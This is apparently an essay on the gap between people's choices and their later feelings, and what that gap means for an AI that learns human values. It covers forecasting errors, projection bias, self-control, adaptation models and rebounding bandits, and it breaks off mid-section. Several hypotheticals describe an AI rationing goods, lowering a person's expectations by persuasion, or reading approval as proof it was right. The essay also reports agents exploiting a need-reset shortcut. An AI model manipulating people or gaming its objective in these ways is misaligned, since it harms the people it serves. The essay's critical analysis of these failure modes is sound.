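An AI that relied on first ratings would always choose A. That is the right choice for someone who will hear the song once or twice, but by the fifth play the listener enjoys both equally. After nine plays the two songs have given the same total enjoyment, and from the tenth play on B is ahead. An AI that asked only at the end, after 17 plays, would conclude that A is a terrible song, though the listener might love it again after a break.

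First ratings also affect which items the AI offers again. If it drops everything that scores below 60, it will lose the unfamiliar yogurt before anyone has got used to it, and will have no later ratings to correct the error. Some of the items it keeps will have got a high first rating by luck, perhaps because the listener was in a good mood. Their later ratings will tend to fall even if nobody is tired of them, and the AI could easily mistake the drop for satiation. It could avoid this by replaying some songs regardless of their first rating.

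Chatbot developers face the same problem when they train a reward model on single answers. A rater may find a compliment at the start of a reply charming and prefer that reply, but a user may get a similar compliment fifty times in a week. The rater's choice contains no information about how the fiftieth one feels.

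## Comparisons of choices with later feelings

The rater who liked the compliment never had to read it fifty times, so nobody could compare her choice with how she would have felt later. Other researchers have made this kind of comparison by recording what people choose or predict, then finding out what the same people, or others in the same situation, later feel or do.

People's choices often conflict with their later feelings, and the reason matters to an AI that learns from both. People may be wrong about how something will make them feel, or they may know and still fail to do what they planned. They may also want something other than to feel good, in which case they have made no mistake. Information could help someone who misjudges the future, and a lock on the biscuit tin could help someone who can't stick to a plan, but a woman who works nights to pay for her daughter's training may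 need neither.

### Predicting how one will feel

Affective forecasting means predicting one's own future feelings. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) compared people's predictions of how happy they would be after various events with the happiness of people who had been through them. Students who had never had a break-up rated their happiness at 5.27 on a scale from 1 to 7, and expected it to be 3.89 two months after one. Students whose relationships had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42. Single students were much better at predicting the effect of a new relationship. They expected their happiness to be 5.79 after six months, and students in relationships averaged between 5.7 and 5.9.

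The best-known of these studies was about tenure, a permanent university post. Assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted how happy they would be after getting or not getting it, and people who had already received a decision reported how happy they were.

| Time since decision | Got tenure: predicted | Got tenure: actual | Denied: predicted | Denied: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
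| Up to 5 years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6 to 10 years | 5.65 | 5.82 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years, but the actual difference was about 0.5. Their predictions for the later years were roughly right.

However, only seven people who had recently been denied tenure replied, and their answers varied widely. Gilbert and colleagues calculated that chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 3.42 and 4.71 only about 4% of the time. Their test assumes that answers vary equally in both groups. Without that assumption, the figure is about 14%, which most researchers would not count as significant. The professors who most dreaded rejection may also have worked hardest to avoid it, so those who were denied tenure may have been the ones who dreaded it less.

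To deal with that second problem, Gilbert and colleagues followed the same people before and after an event they could not control. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas and reached 25 of them a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had rated their happiness at 5.00 and expected it to fall to 4.07 if she lost, but a month after the election they rated it at 5.33. They had also come to think better of the winner, George W. Bush, which they had not expected, even though he had not yet taken office.

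Gilbert and colleagues explain this with the "psychological immune system", the excuses and reinterpretations that people use to make bad news bearable. People don't foresee that they will do this, so they expect to be unhappy for longer than they are. The explanation fits the three studies, where the errors were moderately large for bad events and close to zero for good ones.

An AI that relied on such predictions would be too cautious. It might advise a man against applying for a job because he expected a rejection to ruin his year. But the AI would also be wrong to assume that people always recover faster than they expect, since the panel studies found lasting drops in satisfaction after unemployment and disability.

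### Do people misunderstand the question?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that part of the error comes from how researchers word their questions. In a typical study, people imagine an event and then predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Someone who has just imagined her candidate losing may think the question is about how she will feel about the loss. Weeks later, a researcher asks how happy she is in general, without mentioning the election, and she may be thinking about something else. Her two answers will then differ even if she predicted her reaction to the loss perfectly.

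Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students around the 2008 US presidential election. Supporters of John McCain predicted a happiness of about 3 out of 9 if Barack Obama won, whether the question was about happiness in general or about the result. After Obama won, those asked about their general happiness were much happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations, while those asked about the result were about as unhappy as they had predicted. In a follow-up study, at least three quarters of the students asked the "in general" question said they had understood it to be about the election.

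Clearer questions reduced the error by about two thirds among students who got a lower exam grade than they expected. In the first group, these students had predicted a happiness of 4.42 and later reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. A second group first answered separate questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it obvious that happiness "in general" meant something other than feelings about the grade. Students in this group who got a disappointing grade had predicted 5.40 and later reported 6.03, an error of 0.63 points.

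Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. On average, people overestimated their reactions by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers waited after the event and then asked them how they felt in general. The error was 0.37 standard deviations when researchers waited but asked how they felt about the event, and about zero when researchers asked that immediately.

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had worked on the 1998 studies, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They objected that the meta-analysis had left out many studies that contradicted its claim and miscoded others, and that the results of the new experiments had alternative explanations. With their corrections, the error for immediate questions about the event was about 0.50 standard deviations instead of zero.

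One disagreement was over whether a question asked two minutes after an event counts as immediate. *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) tested this with a newspaper article about a child's death. People who read a summary of the article predicted how bad reading all of it would make them feel, and their average prediction was 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Among people who did read it, the average was 4.33 immediately afterwards, 3.41 after a few questions about matters such as how well written it was, and 2.93 after a neutral two-minute video. Only the immediate rating was statistically indistinguishable from the prediction. Two minutes is therefore long enough for some feelings to fade, so a study that waits that long can make an accurate prediction look inaccurate.

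Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their overall mood, but they dispute how well people predict their feelings while they are thinking about the event. Gilbert and colleagues anticipated part of the objection in 1998, arguing that when people fail to realize they will soon be thinking about other things, that is itself a forecasting error. This argument is fair when people understand the question, but the exam study suggests that many don't.

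An AI could ask people separately how they feel when they think about an event and how often they think about it. Suppose a man who misses a promotion feels 3 out of 9 when he thinks about it and 7 the rest of the time. If he thinks about it for a tenth of his waking hours, his average mood is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.6. If he had expected to think about it half the time, he would have predicted an average of 5. He would have been right about how the disappointment felt but overestimated how often he would feel it. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which college football fans made this mistake about the result of a game.

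### Snacks, coats and convertibles

Projection bias is the tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested it by offering free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. The employees chose a snack to be delivered a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The researchers also varied the time of day when the employees chose. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. The table shows roughly what share of people chose an unhealthy snack.

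| When they chose | Snack due after lunch | Snack due late in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| After lunch | 26% | 56% |
| Late in the afternoon | 44% | 78% |

People allowed for how hungry they would be the following week. But being hungry when they chose also raised the share of unhealthy choices by about 20 percentage points, even though it did not predict their hunger the following week.

In 2003 the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin expressed this kind of error as a formula:

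predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

α runs from 0, for someone who predicts their future feelings perfectly, to 1, for someone who assumes they will always feel as they do now. In Read and van Leeuwen's analysis, future hunger had an effect of 0.32 on the choice and present hunger an effect of 0.19, which suggests an α of very roughly 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.32), or 0.37. The two effects were not statistically different, so the true figure could easily be 0.5. An AI that did a household's weekly shop from requests made at five in the afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, would buy more crisps than the household would later want.

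Purchases outside experiments show similar patterns. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied mail orders for cold-weather items. They estimated that customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the day they ordered it was 30°F colder. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* finds, from more than forty million vehicle sales, that purchases of convertibles and four-wheel drives depend heavily on the weather on the day of sale.

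The returns are better evidence of a mistake than the purchases are. A cold morning might remind a man that his coat has a hole in it, and he would be right to order a new one. If he sends the new coat back, his judgement has changed. The effect is modest, so an AI should not treat cold-day orders in general as errors.

Projection bias may not be the only cause. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* finds that people buy more air conditioners on hot days but search less before buying, and suggests that memory and attention can explain this. A hurried customer might choose the wrong coat even if she knows how warm April will be. An AI could separate the two explanations by asking her on a cold day how often she expects to wear the coat, and then counting how often she wears it. If her estimate was accurate but she returned the coat because the sleeves were too short, haste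 is the more likely cause.

### Planning too much variety

People also misjudge satiation. In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990), the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson compared people who chose several items at once, to consume over time, with people who chose each item just before consuming it. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) describes one of his experiments, in which people chose snacks for three separate days. Among those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose each snack on the day.

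A simple formula, based on one that Read and Loewenstein use, shows how a mistake about time could cause this. Suppose a woman values a set of snacks at

A^r + 0.7 × B^r + 0.6 × C^r

where A, B and C are how many she has of each kind. The exponent r lies between 0 and 1, and is lower when she tires of repeats more quickly. If she eats all three snacks in one sitting, r might be 0.5. Three of her favourite, A, are then worth √3, or about 1.7, while one of each is worth 2.3. If she eats them a week apart, she has time to recover and r is close to 1. Now three of A are worth 3 and one of each is still worth only 2.3. She would choose too much variety if she planned three weeks of snacks as though she were going to eat them all that afternoon.

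Choosing variety could also be reasonable if people are unsure what they like and want to spread their risk, or if they want to try everything once. Read and Loewenstein tested both explanations by letting some people taste all the snacks before choosing, which should have reduced their desire for variety if uncertainty or curiosity caused it. Their results supported neither explanation. They concluded that people treat long gaps as if they were short, and treat choices they make together as a package that ought to be varied.

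Simonson's comparison shows that plans differ from later choices, but not that anyone enjoyed the varied snacks less. Other evidence suggests that people overestimate how much they will tire of things. In the study where people came to like a yogurt they ate every day for a week, they also listened to the same piece of music each day, and their liking for the music fell less than they had predicted.

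An AI that learned from a woman's weekly grocery order would infer that she likes variety, but one that watched her at a vending machine would infer that she has a firm favourite. Either AI could offer to let her decide later, and see whether she still wanted the second and third kinds of snack on the days she had planned to eat them.

### Knowing better and doing it anyway

In the second half of the Amsterdam experiment, Read and van Leeuwen returned with the snacks and let people choose again. About half had originally asked for something unhealthy, but about five in six took something unhealthy when the snacks arrived. Among those who had asked for fruit, 82% of the hungry and 62% to 69% of the others switched. Hardly anyone switched from chocolate to fruit.

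Projection bias can't explain most of this. Some people made both choices late in the afternoon, when they were about equally hungry, so they could tell what they would want from how they already felt. They still chose unhealthy snacks more often the second time. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

They illustrate the conflict with a model in which people count immediate benefits in full and halve all later ones. Suppose fruit gives a benefit of 25 when someone eats it and 200 later, while chocolate gives 100 both times. If the snack is available now, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate 100 + 50 = 150, so the person takes the chocolate. If the snack is a week away, the person halves both benefits. Fruit is then worth 112.5 and chocolate 100, so the person plans to eat fruit.

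This example assumes that fruit is better overall. The experiment doesn't establish that, because Read and van Leeuwen did not ask people how much they enjoyed their snacks or whether they regretted them. Someone who tells a stranger at the office that she would like an apple may also be trying to look sensible. An AI that saw her switch would know that her two choices conflict, but not which one is better for her.

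Studies of social media come closer to answering that because they also measure feelings. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly chose some of those who would accept $102 or less and paid them to deactivate.

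Deactivating Facebook for four weeks gave participants about an extra hour a day, and they spent some of it watching television alone and some with friends and family. Their reported wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations relative to the control group. After the four weeks, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group did and wanted up to 14% less money to give it up again.

An AI that valued Facebook by people's asking price would conclude that a month without it did them about $100 of harm, while an AI that used their reported wellbeing would conclude that the month did them good. Their asking price fell after the month, which suggests that some had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. But they still asked for most of the original amount, so forecasting errors that a month's experience could correct explain only a small part of the gap. They also knew less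 about the news, which a wellbeing score would barely reflect. The result may not apply to the keenest users, who had asked for more than $102, and participants who already believed that Facebook was bad for them may have been inclined to report feeling better without it.

*Digital Addiction*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), distinguishes habit from lack of self-control. A habit forms when using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. Such a habit is not necessarily a mistake, since practising the piano can also make a person want to play more. A person lacks self-control if she uses the app more than she would have chosen in advance.

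The researchers tested for each in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. To test for habit, they paid some people for three weeks to spend less time on social media, web browsers and YouTube. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that using these apps less had weakened a habit. To test for self-control, they let some people set daily time limits that took effect the following day. Anyone who already used their phone as they intended would have had no reason to set a limit that stopped them, but people given this option cut their use by 22 minutes a day.

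Using a model fitted to these results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. An AI trained to maximize minutes of use would count that share as evidence of what people value. An AI that assumed all heavy use was compulsive would wrongly discount the other 69%.

### Choosing for more than happiness

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) provides the best evidence against the impression so far that the gap between choice and feeling is mostly some kind of failure. The researchers described pairs of options to people, such as a well-paid job that left less time for sleep and a lower-paid job that left more, and asked which they would choose and which would give them greater wellbeing. In the version of the study where the two questions were most comparable, the answers matched 83% of the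 time.

People were systematically more likely to choose the option with more money than to say it would make them happier. Their choices also depended on how they expected each option to affect their family's happiness, their sense of purpose, their control over their lives and their social status, even after the researchers accounted for predicted wellbeing. For example, someone might take a demanding job to support his parents even though he expects it to make him more tired and less cheerful.

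These were hypothetical choices, but the same economists found something similar in a 2014 study of 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students' rankings implied different trade-offs than their predictions of how happy they would be, for example between prestige and other features of a post. Their predicted life evaluations, given as ladder ratings, came closer to the actual rankings than predicted happiness did. At least for these students, an AI that had to use a wellbeing measure in place of choices would therefore have done better with life evaluation than with happiness.

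Neither study can show that people choose well, because both compare choices with *predicted* wellbeing. If the medical students were all wrong about how they would feel at a famous hospital, their choices could still match their predictions perfectly. The 83% figure is evidence against widespread self-control failures in decisions of this kind, and against the idea that people ignore their own happiness. It doesn't measure forecasting errors, so it is compatible with everything Gilbert and colleagues found.

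Commuting shows how hard it can be to decide between these explanations. Economists usually assume that people accept a long commute only if higher pay or better housing makes up for it. If so, people with long commutes should be as satisfied as everyone else. In *Stress that Doesn't Pay*, Stutzer and Frey (2008) found that people with long commutes in the German panel were less satisfied.

This could be a forecasting error. A family viewing a house in the suburbs may picture the garden clearly but barely think about the traffic, and then get used to the garden. The family may also have another aim, such as a better school, which benefits the children but doesn't show up in the commuter's own rating. And the finding may not hold everywhere. *The relationship between well-being and commuting revisited* (Dickerson, Hole and Munford, 2014) found no general link between longer commutes and lower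 wellbeing in British panel data. An AI that told every commuter to move closer to work would be relying on a disputed average and guessing at its cause.

### Data that would separate the explanations

An AI needs more than a record of choices and moods to tell these cases apart. Suppose a woman spends an hour on a social media feed every evening and reports a worse mood afterwards. It would help to know how she expected to feel when she opened the feed, what she had planned to do that evening, and whether she would accept help in keeping to the plan.

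| What else the AI finds out | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| She expected to enjoy the hour, and cuts down after seeing her own mood records | Forecasting error |
| She expected to feel worse, meant to stop after ten minutes, and sets a limit when the AI offers one | Lack of self-control |
| She expected to feel worse, planned to spend the hour anyway, and turns down the limit because her brother posts about his illness there | Another aim |

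If the AI asks about her plans only when she is bored or lonely, projection bias may distort her answers, so it should ask when she is in different moods. It should also ask separately how she feels while using the feed and how her evening goes as a whole, to avoid the confusion that Levine and colleagues found.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so a woman who turns down a limit on her feed use may still need one. The AI could ask her to predict how long she will spend on the feed next week, then compare her prediction with the time she spends. If she keeps predicting ten minutes and spending an hour, her refusal is weak evidence that she wants to spend the hour there.

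Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they made a choice is less reliable than it seems. The Texas voters who had voted against Bush had a higher opinion of him within a month of his victory, before he had begun to govern. A woman might similarly come to like a different flat, job or newsfeed that an AI had chosen for her. If the AI took her approval as proof that it had understood what she wanted, it could make almost any choice she could tolerate and conclude that it had been right.

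## Theories of why pleasure fades

Many of the findings so far would make sense if feelings depended on how things compare with what a person expected, rather than on how good they are. A pay rise would then feel good only until the person came to expect the new salary. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all built models of this kind. An AI that maximized such a feeling would be maximizing pleasant surprises, and it could do that while giving people very little.

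### A scale with limited room

Evolution may have favoured feelings that adapt because they help people choose. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) treat happiness as a tool for ranking options. They assume that the brain keeps happiness between a minimum and a maximum, and that it can't tell two options apart if the happiness expected from each is too similar.

Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she notices only differences of at least 1 point. If the scale has to cover every harvest from 0 to 100 pieces of fruit, a tree with 50 pieces feels 0.6 points better than a tree with 44, so she can't choose between them. If the scale covers only harvests from 40 to 50, the gap is 6 points. But if a drought then leaves 5 to 15 pieces on each tree, all the trees feel equally terrible until her scale moves down. Rayo and Becker compare this adjustment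 to a pupil opening in the dark.

In Rayo and Becker's model, the best scale makes the forager as happy as she can be if her harvest reaches a reference point, and as unhappy as she can be if it falls short. The reference point is the harvest she should expect if she chooses well. They work through several cases in their 2005 draft. If conditions drift at random, yesterday's harvest is the best guide to today's and becomes the reference point. Her average happiness is then the same in rich years as in poor ones. If her neighbours share the same weather, their harvests also show how well she could have done, so she compares herself with them. The model predicts that a neighbour who has always been richer will bother her less than one who has just overtaken her.

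The model explains how adaptation could be useful, but doesn't show that it evolved for that reason. It assumes that natural selection produced the best possible scale for hunter-gatherers. Its account of neighbours also fits the evidence only partly. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) found that unequal outcomes lowered people's average momentary happiness even when they got more than others.

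Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, argue that natural selection shaped emotions solely to change behaviour in ways that help people reproduce, and they criticize economists for measuring welfare by self-rated happiness. If Burnham and Phelan are right, a forager's mood may reliably steer her towards fruit but be a poor measure of how well her life is going.

### Happiness in a gambling task

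*A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on how feelings respond to expectations from minute to minute. Researchers gave 26 people £20 each and scanned their brains while they made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants rated how happy they were at that moment. Their money grew to £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be chance.

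The researchers explained the ratings with this equation:

happiness(t) = w0 + w1 Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w2 Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w3 Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

Each sum runs over all choices j up to the current one, t. CR is the certain reward if the person chose it, and EV is the expected value of the gamble if she chose that instead. RPE, the reward prediction error, is what the gamble paid minus its expected value. The forgetting factor γ averaged 0.61, so a reward from five choices ago counted about 8% (0.61^5) as much as one she had just received. The constant w0 is her baseline mood, which *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* interprets as a set point.

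Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report weights of 0.52 for guaranteed rewards, 0.35 for expected values and 0.80 for prediction errors. Suppose a woman has an even chance of winning £2 or nothing. The expected value is £1, which adds 0.35 to her happiness while she waits. If she wins nothing, the prediction error of −£1 takes away 0.80, leaving her 0.45 below where she started. If she had instead faced an even chance of losing £2 or losing nothing, the same outcome of £0 would have left her 0.45 above where she started.

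Rutledge and colleagues point out that an airline could exploit this. Suppose it tells a passenger that her flight has a 50% chance of a six-hour delay and a 50% chance of none, so she expects to lose three hours. If the plane then leaves one hour late, she is two hours better off than she expected. If hours counted like pounds, the net effect would be −3 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.80 = +0.55, while an unexpected one-hour delay would give −0.80. But while she waited, the warning would have an effect of −1.05. Lowering expectations makes outcomes more pleasant but makes the time before them worse.

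The same pattern appeared when 18,420 people played a version of the game on their phones. A preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed the results, according to FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

However, the phone data are weak evidence that expectations matter. Daswani and Leike found that the equation's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.60 on average, but a model based only on recent rewards did almost as well, at 0.59. The expected reward in the game was close to zero, so getting a reward and being pleasantly surprised were nearly the same. In one of the laboratory experiments, which separates the two better, happiness rose with what a gamble paid and fell with what the person could have expected it to pay.

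The kind of surprise may matter too. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. People's happiness followed their errors in predicting the probability, which helped them learn the task, but not their errors in predicting reward size, which were no use for learning it.

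The 2014 equation also does not produce adaptation by itself. Someone who received a guaranteed £1 after every choice would eventually be 0.52 / (1 − 0.61) = 1.33 above her baseline and stay there. Rutledge and colleagues expect people to adapt to a lasting change in rewards by updating their expectations, but the task did not test this.

### Happiness in a familiar world

Daswani and Leike go further and define happiness as prediction error alone. Their definition is for reinforcement learning programs:

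happiness = reward + d × new estimate − old estimate

The estimates are the program's forecasts of its total future reward, and d is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In one of their examples, an airline passenger gets a free drink just before she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small reward, but her estimate of future reward falls sharply, so she is unhappy.

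They prove that a program with correct estimates has an expected happiness of zero, whatever it does. For example, if d is 0.9 and the program receives a reward of 10 at every step, its correct estimate is 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. Its happiness is then 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0. With a reward of 1,000 at every step, its happiness would still be zero. If the rewards depend on chance, good and bad luck cancel out on average.

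*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) applies the same idea to other emotions. In this theory, joy and distress are signals that things have just become better or worse than expected, and fear is the distress of imagining such a change for the worse.

The definition leaves out a lot about human happiness. Daswani and Leike acknowledge that it doesn't explain why some people are consistently happier than others. It also implies that a program could easily be happy at every step by being pessimistic, with estimates always lower than the worst possible future, though Daswani and Leike note that such a program wouldn't take any sensible actions.

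### What dissatisfaction is good for

If adaptation makes happiness so hard to keep, it may have some other benefit. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for one by simulating simple agents that searched a grid of 49 squares for food. The agents learned from a signal with three parts:

signal = w1 × reward + w2 × (reward − expectation) + w3 × (reward − aspiration)

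The reward was 1 for each step on the food square and usually 0 elsewhere. The expectation was the agent's current estimate of the value of its action, so it changed with experience, while the aspiration was a fixed standard that the researchers chose. They tried many combinations of weights to see which agents collected the most food.

When the food stayed in one place, agents collected 1,322 units in 2,500 steps if they learned only from the reward, and 2,097 if they learned only from comparing the reward with an aspiration. With an aspiration of 0.9, an empty square gives a signal of −0.9, so the agent soon leaves the squares it has tried and explores new ones.

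The benefits were larger when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, reward-only agents collected 840 units, expectation-only agents 1,483, aspiration-only agents 2,669, and agents with both expectations and aspirations 2,846. In a simpler test with four squares, the reward-only agent valued the food square so highly that it stayed there long after the food had gone, while the agent that had adapted to the food left much sooner.

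The same signal could also leave agents dissatisfied for no benefit. When Dubey and colleagues gave agents ten options of nearly equal value, those with aspirations did no better than the others but got a lower signal throughout. When the options' values kept changing, the most successful agent's aspiration kept rising, so its signal got worse even as it earned more.

Agents with very low aspirations had the opposite problem. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets a signal of +0.1 from an empty square, so it has no reason to leave and will probably never find the food. Someone who looked only at this signal would think the agent was doing well.

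In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) added a signal modelled on pain to their agents. They compared "chronic pain" and "normal pain" agents that also learned from rewards and expectations, in a world where the food moved. The best chronic-pain agents collected 4,215 units on average, compared with 3,814 for the best normal-pain agents, even though the chronic-pain agents' cumulative wellbeing, as the researchers defined it, was negative throughout.

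These are very simple programs, and calling the signal happiness is only an analogy. Comparison helped partly because the agents otherwise explored at random. In one task with ten unchanging options, a standard algorithm that tracks its uncertainty beat all the agents with aspirations. Dissatisfaction may therefore be an easy way to make a simple learner explore, rather than something every good learner needs.

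### Maximizing a feeling that adapts

A small example shows what could go wrong if an AI maximized a feeling of this kind. Suppose a woman's feeling each day is x − e, where x is the amount of goods she gets and e is the amount she expects. Overnight, e moves halfway to x, as it did for Frederick and Loewenstein's salesman. She starts by expecting nothing.

In this example, a person's feeling each day is what she gets minus what she expected. Her expectation starts at zero and moves each night by half of that day's feeling. If she gets 10 units every day, she feels 10 on the first day, 5 on the second and 2.5 on the third. Her feelings add up to twice the total change in her expectation, which is twice her final expectation because her expectation started at zero.

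| Plan for ten days | Units of goods | Final expectation | Total feeling | Feeling per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 every day | 100 | 9.99 | 19.98 | 0.20 |
| 1 on the first day, rising by 1 a day to 10 | 55 | 9.00 | 18.00 | 0.33 |
| Nothing until 10 on the last day | 10 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

If goods were free and a person could get at most 10 a day for ten days, an AI maximizing her total feeling would give her 10 every day. The early goods would add very little, because a unit adds 1 to the total on the last day, a half on the day before and only 1/512 on the first day. If goods were scarce and the AI had only 55 units, it would give her nothing for four days, 5 units on the fifth day and 10 on each of the last five. Her total feeling would be 19.53, more than if the same goods had arrived in steadily rising amounts.

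Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, derives a related result for a learner that chooses goals by how much positive surprise they should bring. Each prediction error is the reward plus the discounted next estimate, minus the current estimate. When the learner adds up the discounted errors, every estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves

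expected total prediction error = true value − estimated value

The result assumes that the estimates stay fixed, or change only slowly, while the learner adds up the errors. The estimated value is then a constant, so maximizing surprise is the same as maximizing true value. In the example, keeping e at zero would give the three plans totals of 100, 55 and 10, in line with the goods they provide. The AI delays goods only if it accounts for how they will change her expectations. A more accurate model of adaptation would therefore make it treat her worse if it still aimed to maximize x − e.

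She might choose a rising plan herself. Gershman cites research in which people preferred payments that increased over time, even when they received less in total. She seems less likely to choose four days with nothing.

Whether rationing would work on real people depends on how they form their expectations. In Rayo and Becker's draft, doing worse now can make a person happier later if her reference point simply follows past results, but holding back gains nothing if it reflects what she knew was possible. For example, a woman who knew that the AI had been keeping 10 units a day in a cupboard would probably not be delighted to get some on the last day.

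Alternating between good and bad days doesn't help her either. If she gets 10 units every other day, she eventually feels +6.67 on each good day and −6.67 on each bad one, which add up to zero. But an AI that asked for a rating only when it delivered something would record +6.67 every time. With a steady supply, her ratings would fall towards zero, so the AI would learn to alternate.

When pleasure fades through satiation, however, spacing things out can be good for people. *A Taste for Variety* (2024) analyses a person who gets less from an action the more often she does it, and finds that periodic consumption is optimal in the main cases. An AI that treated all fading pleasure alike could correctly learn to serve cake once a week, then wrongly ration heating in the same way.

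The AI could also lower her expectations directly. If it could persuade her every night to expect nothing the next day, 2 units a day would give her a total feeling of 20, slightly more than she gets from 10 units a day without the persuasion.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a similar shortcut by training agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents were rewarded for finishing and for relieving needs that built up over time. When they also had an action that reset their needs to zero, only 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. This happened even though the total reward from relief could never exceed the level of need at the start, a limit that might seem to prevent exploitation.

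The agents didn't learn the best policy, which Metoyer calculated would reset the needs once or twice and still reach the goal. Limiting how much an AI can gain from a shortcut may therefore not stop the shortcut from disrupting its training. In one version of the task, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset made every run succeed.

### When the level matters too

Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade after their win, so their judgement of their lives must depend partly on the level of what they have. The example so far can't be right for life satisfaction, because it implies that lasting good circumstances are worth nothing once a person is used to them.

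The simplest way to include this is to add b × x to each day's feeling, where b is a small positive number. Incomplete adaptation gives the same kind of formula. If only 90% of her expectation is subtracted from what she gets, her feeling is x − 0.9e, which equals 0.1x + 0.9(x − e). Gershman proposes a similar mixture, because even a learner with perfect estimates may prefer more valuable outcomes.

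Suppose other people could also use the goods, so the AI subtracts 0.2 for every unit it gives her. The table shows the net score of each plan for three values of b.

| Plan for ten days | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 every day | −0.02 | 9.98 | 19.98 |
| Rising from 1 to 10 | 7.00 | 12.50 | 18.00 |
| Nothing until 10 on the last day | 8.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

With no level term, the AI would make her wait until the last day. With b at 0.1, it would choose the rising plan, and with b at 0.2, it would give her 10 units every day.

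Even a small level term matters a great deal over a long period. With 10 units a day, the part of her feeling that depends on change can never total more than 20 points. If b is 0.1, the level adds 1 point a day, or nearly 1,100 points over three years. But an AI could easily miss this effect in a short trial. Her feeling would fall from 11 on the first day to about 1 on the tenth, and if her mood normally varied by several points a day, the AI could mistake the remaining 1 point for zero.

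The estimate of b also depends on what the AI measures. An AI that tracked only mood might set b to zero and start rationing, because the Swedish prizes had no clear effect on mood. Rescaling could cause the same mistake by lowering the woman's ratings, and the AI would then withhold things she still enjoyed.

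## Models of a learner that infers values from choices

The AI that rationed a woman's goods knew exactly how her feelings worked, and served her badly only because it maximized the wrong thing. A real AI would also have to work out from data what she enjoys. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of this kind of learning. They specify what the person in the model truly enjoys, so they can see exactly where the learner goes wrong.

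### Two songs and a static learner

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) treats satiation as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options, observes the reward and tries to maximize the total. An option's average reward never changes in the standard version, but in a rebounding bandit the reward falls when the program picks that option and recovers while it picks others.

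Each option has a satiation level s, which follows the rule

s(t) = γ × (s(t−1) + u(t−1))

Here u is 1 if the program picked the option at that step and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. The reward from picking the option is

reward(t) = b − λ × s(t)

where b is the reward when the option is fresh and λ is how strongly satiation reduces it. The full model also adds random noise to s.

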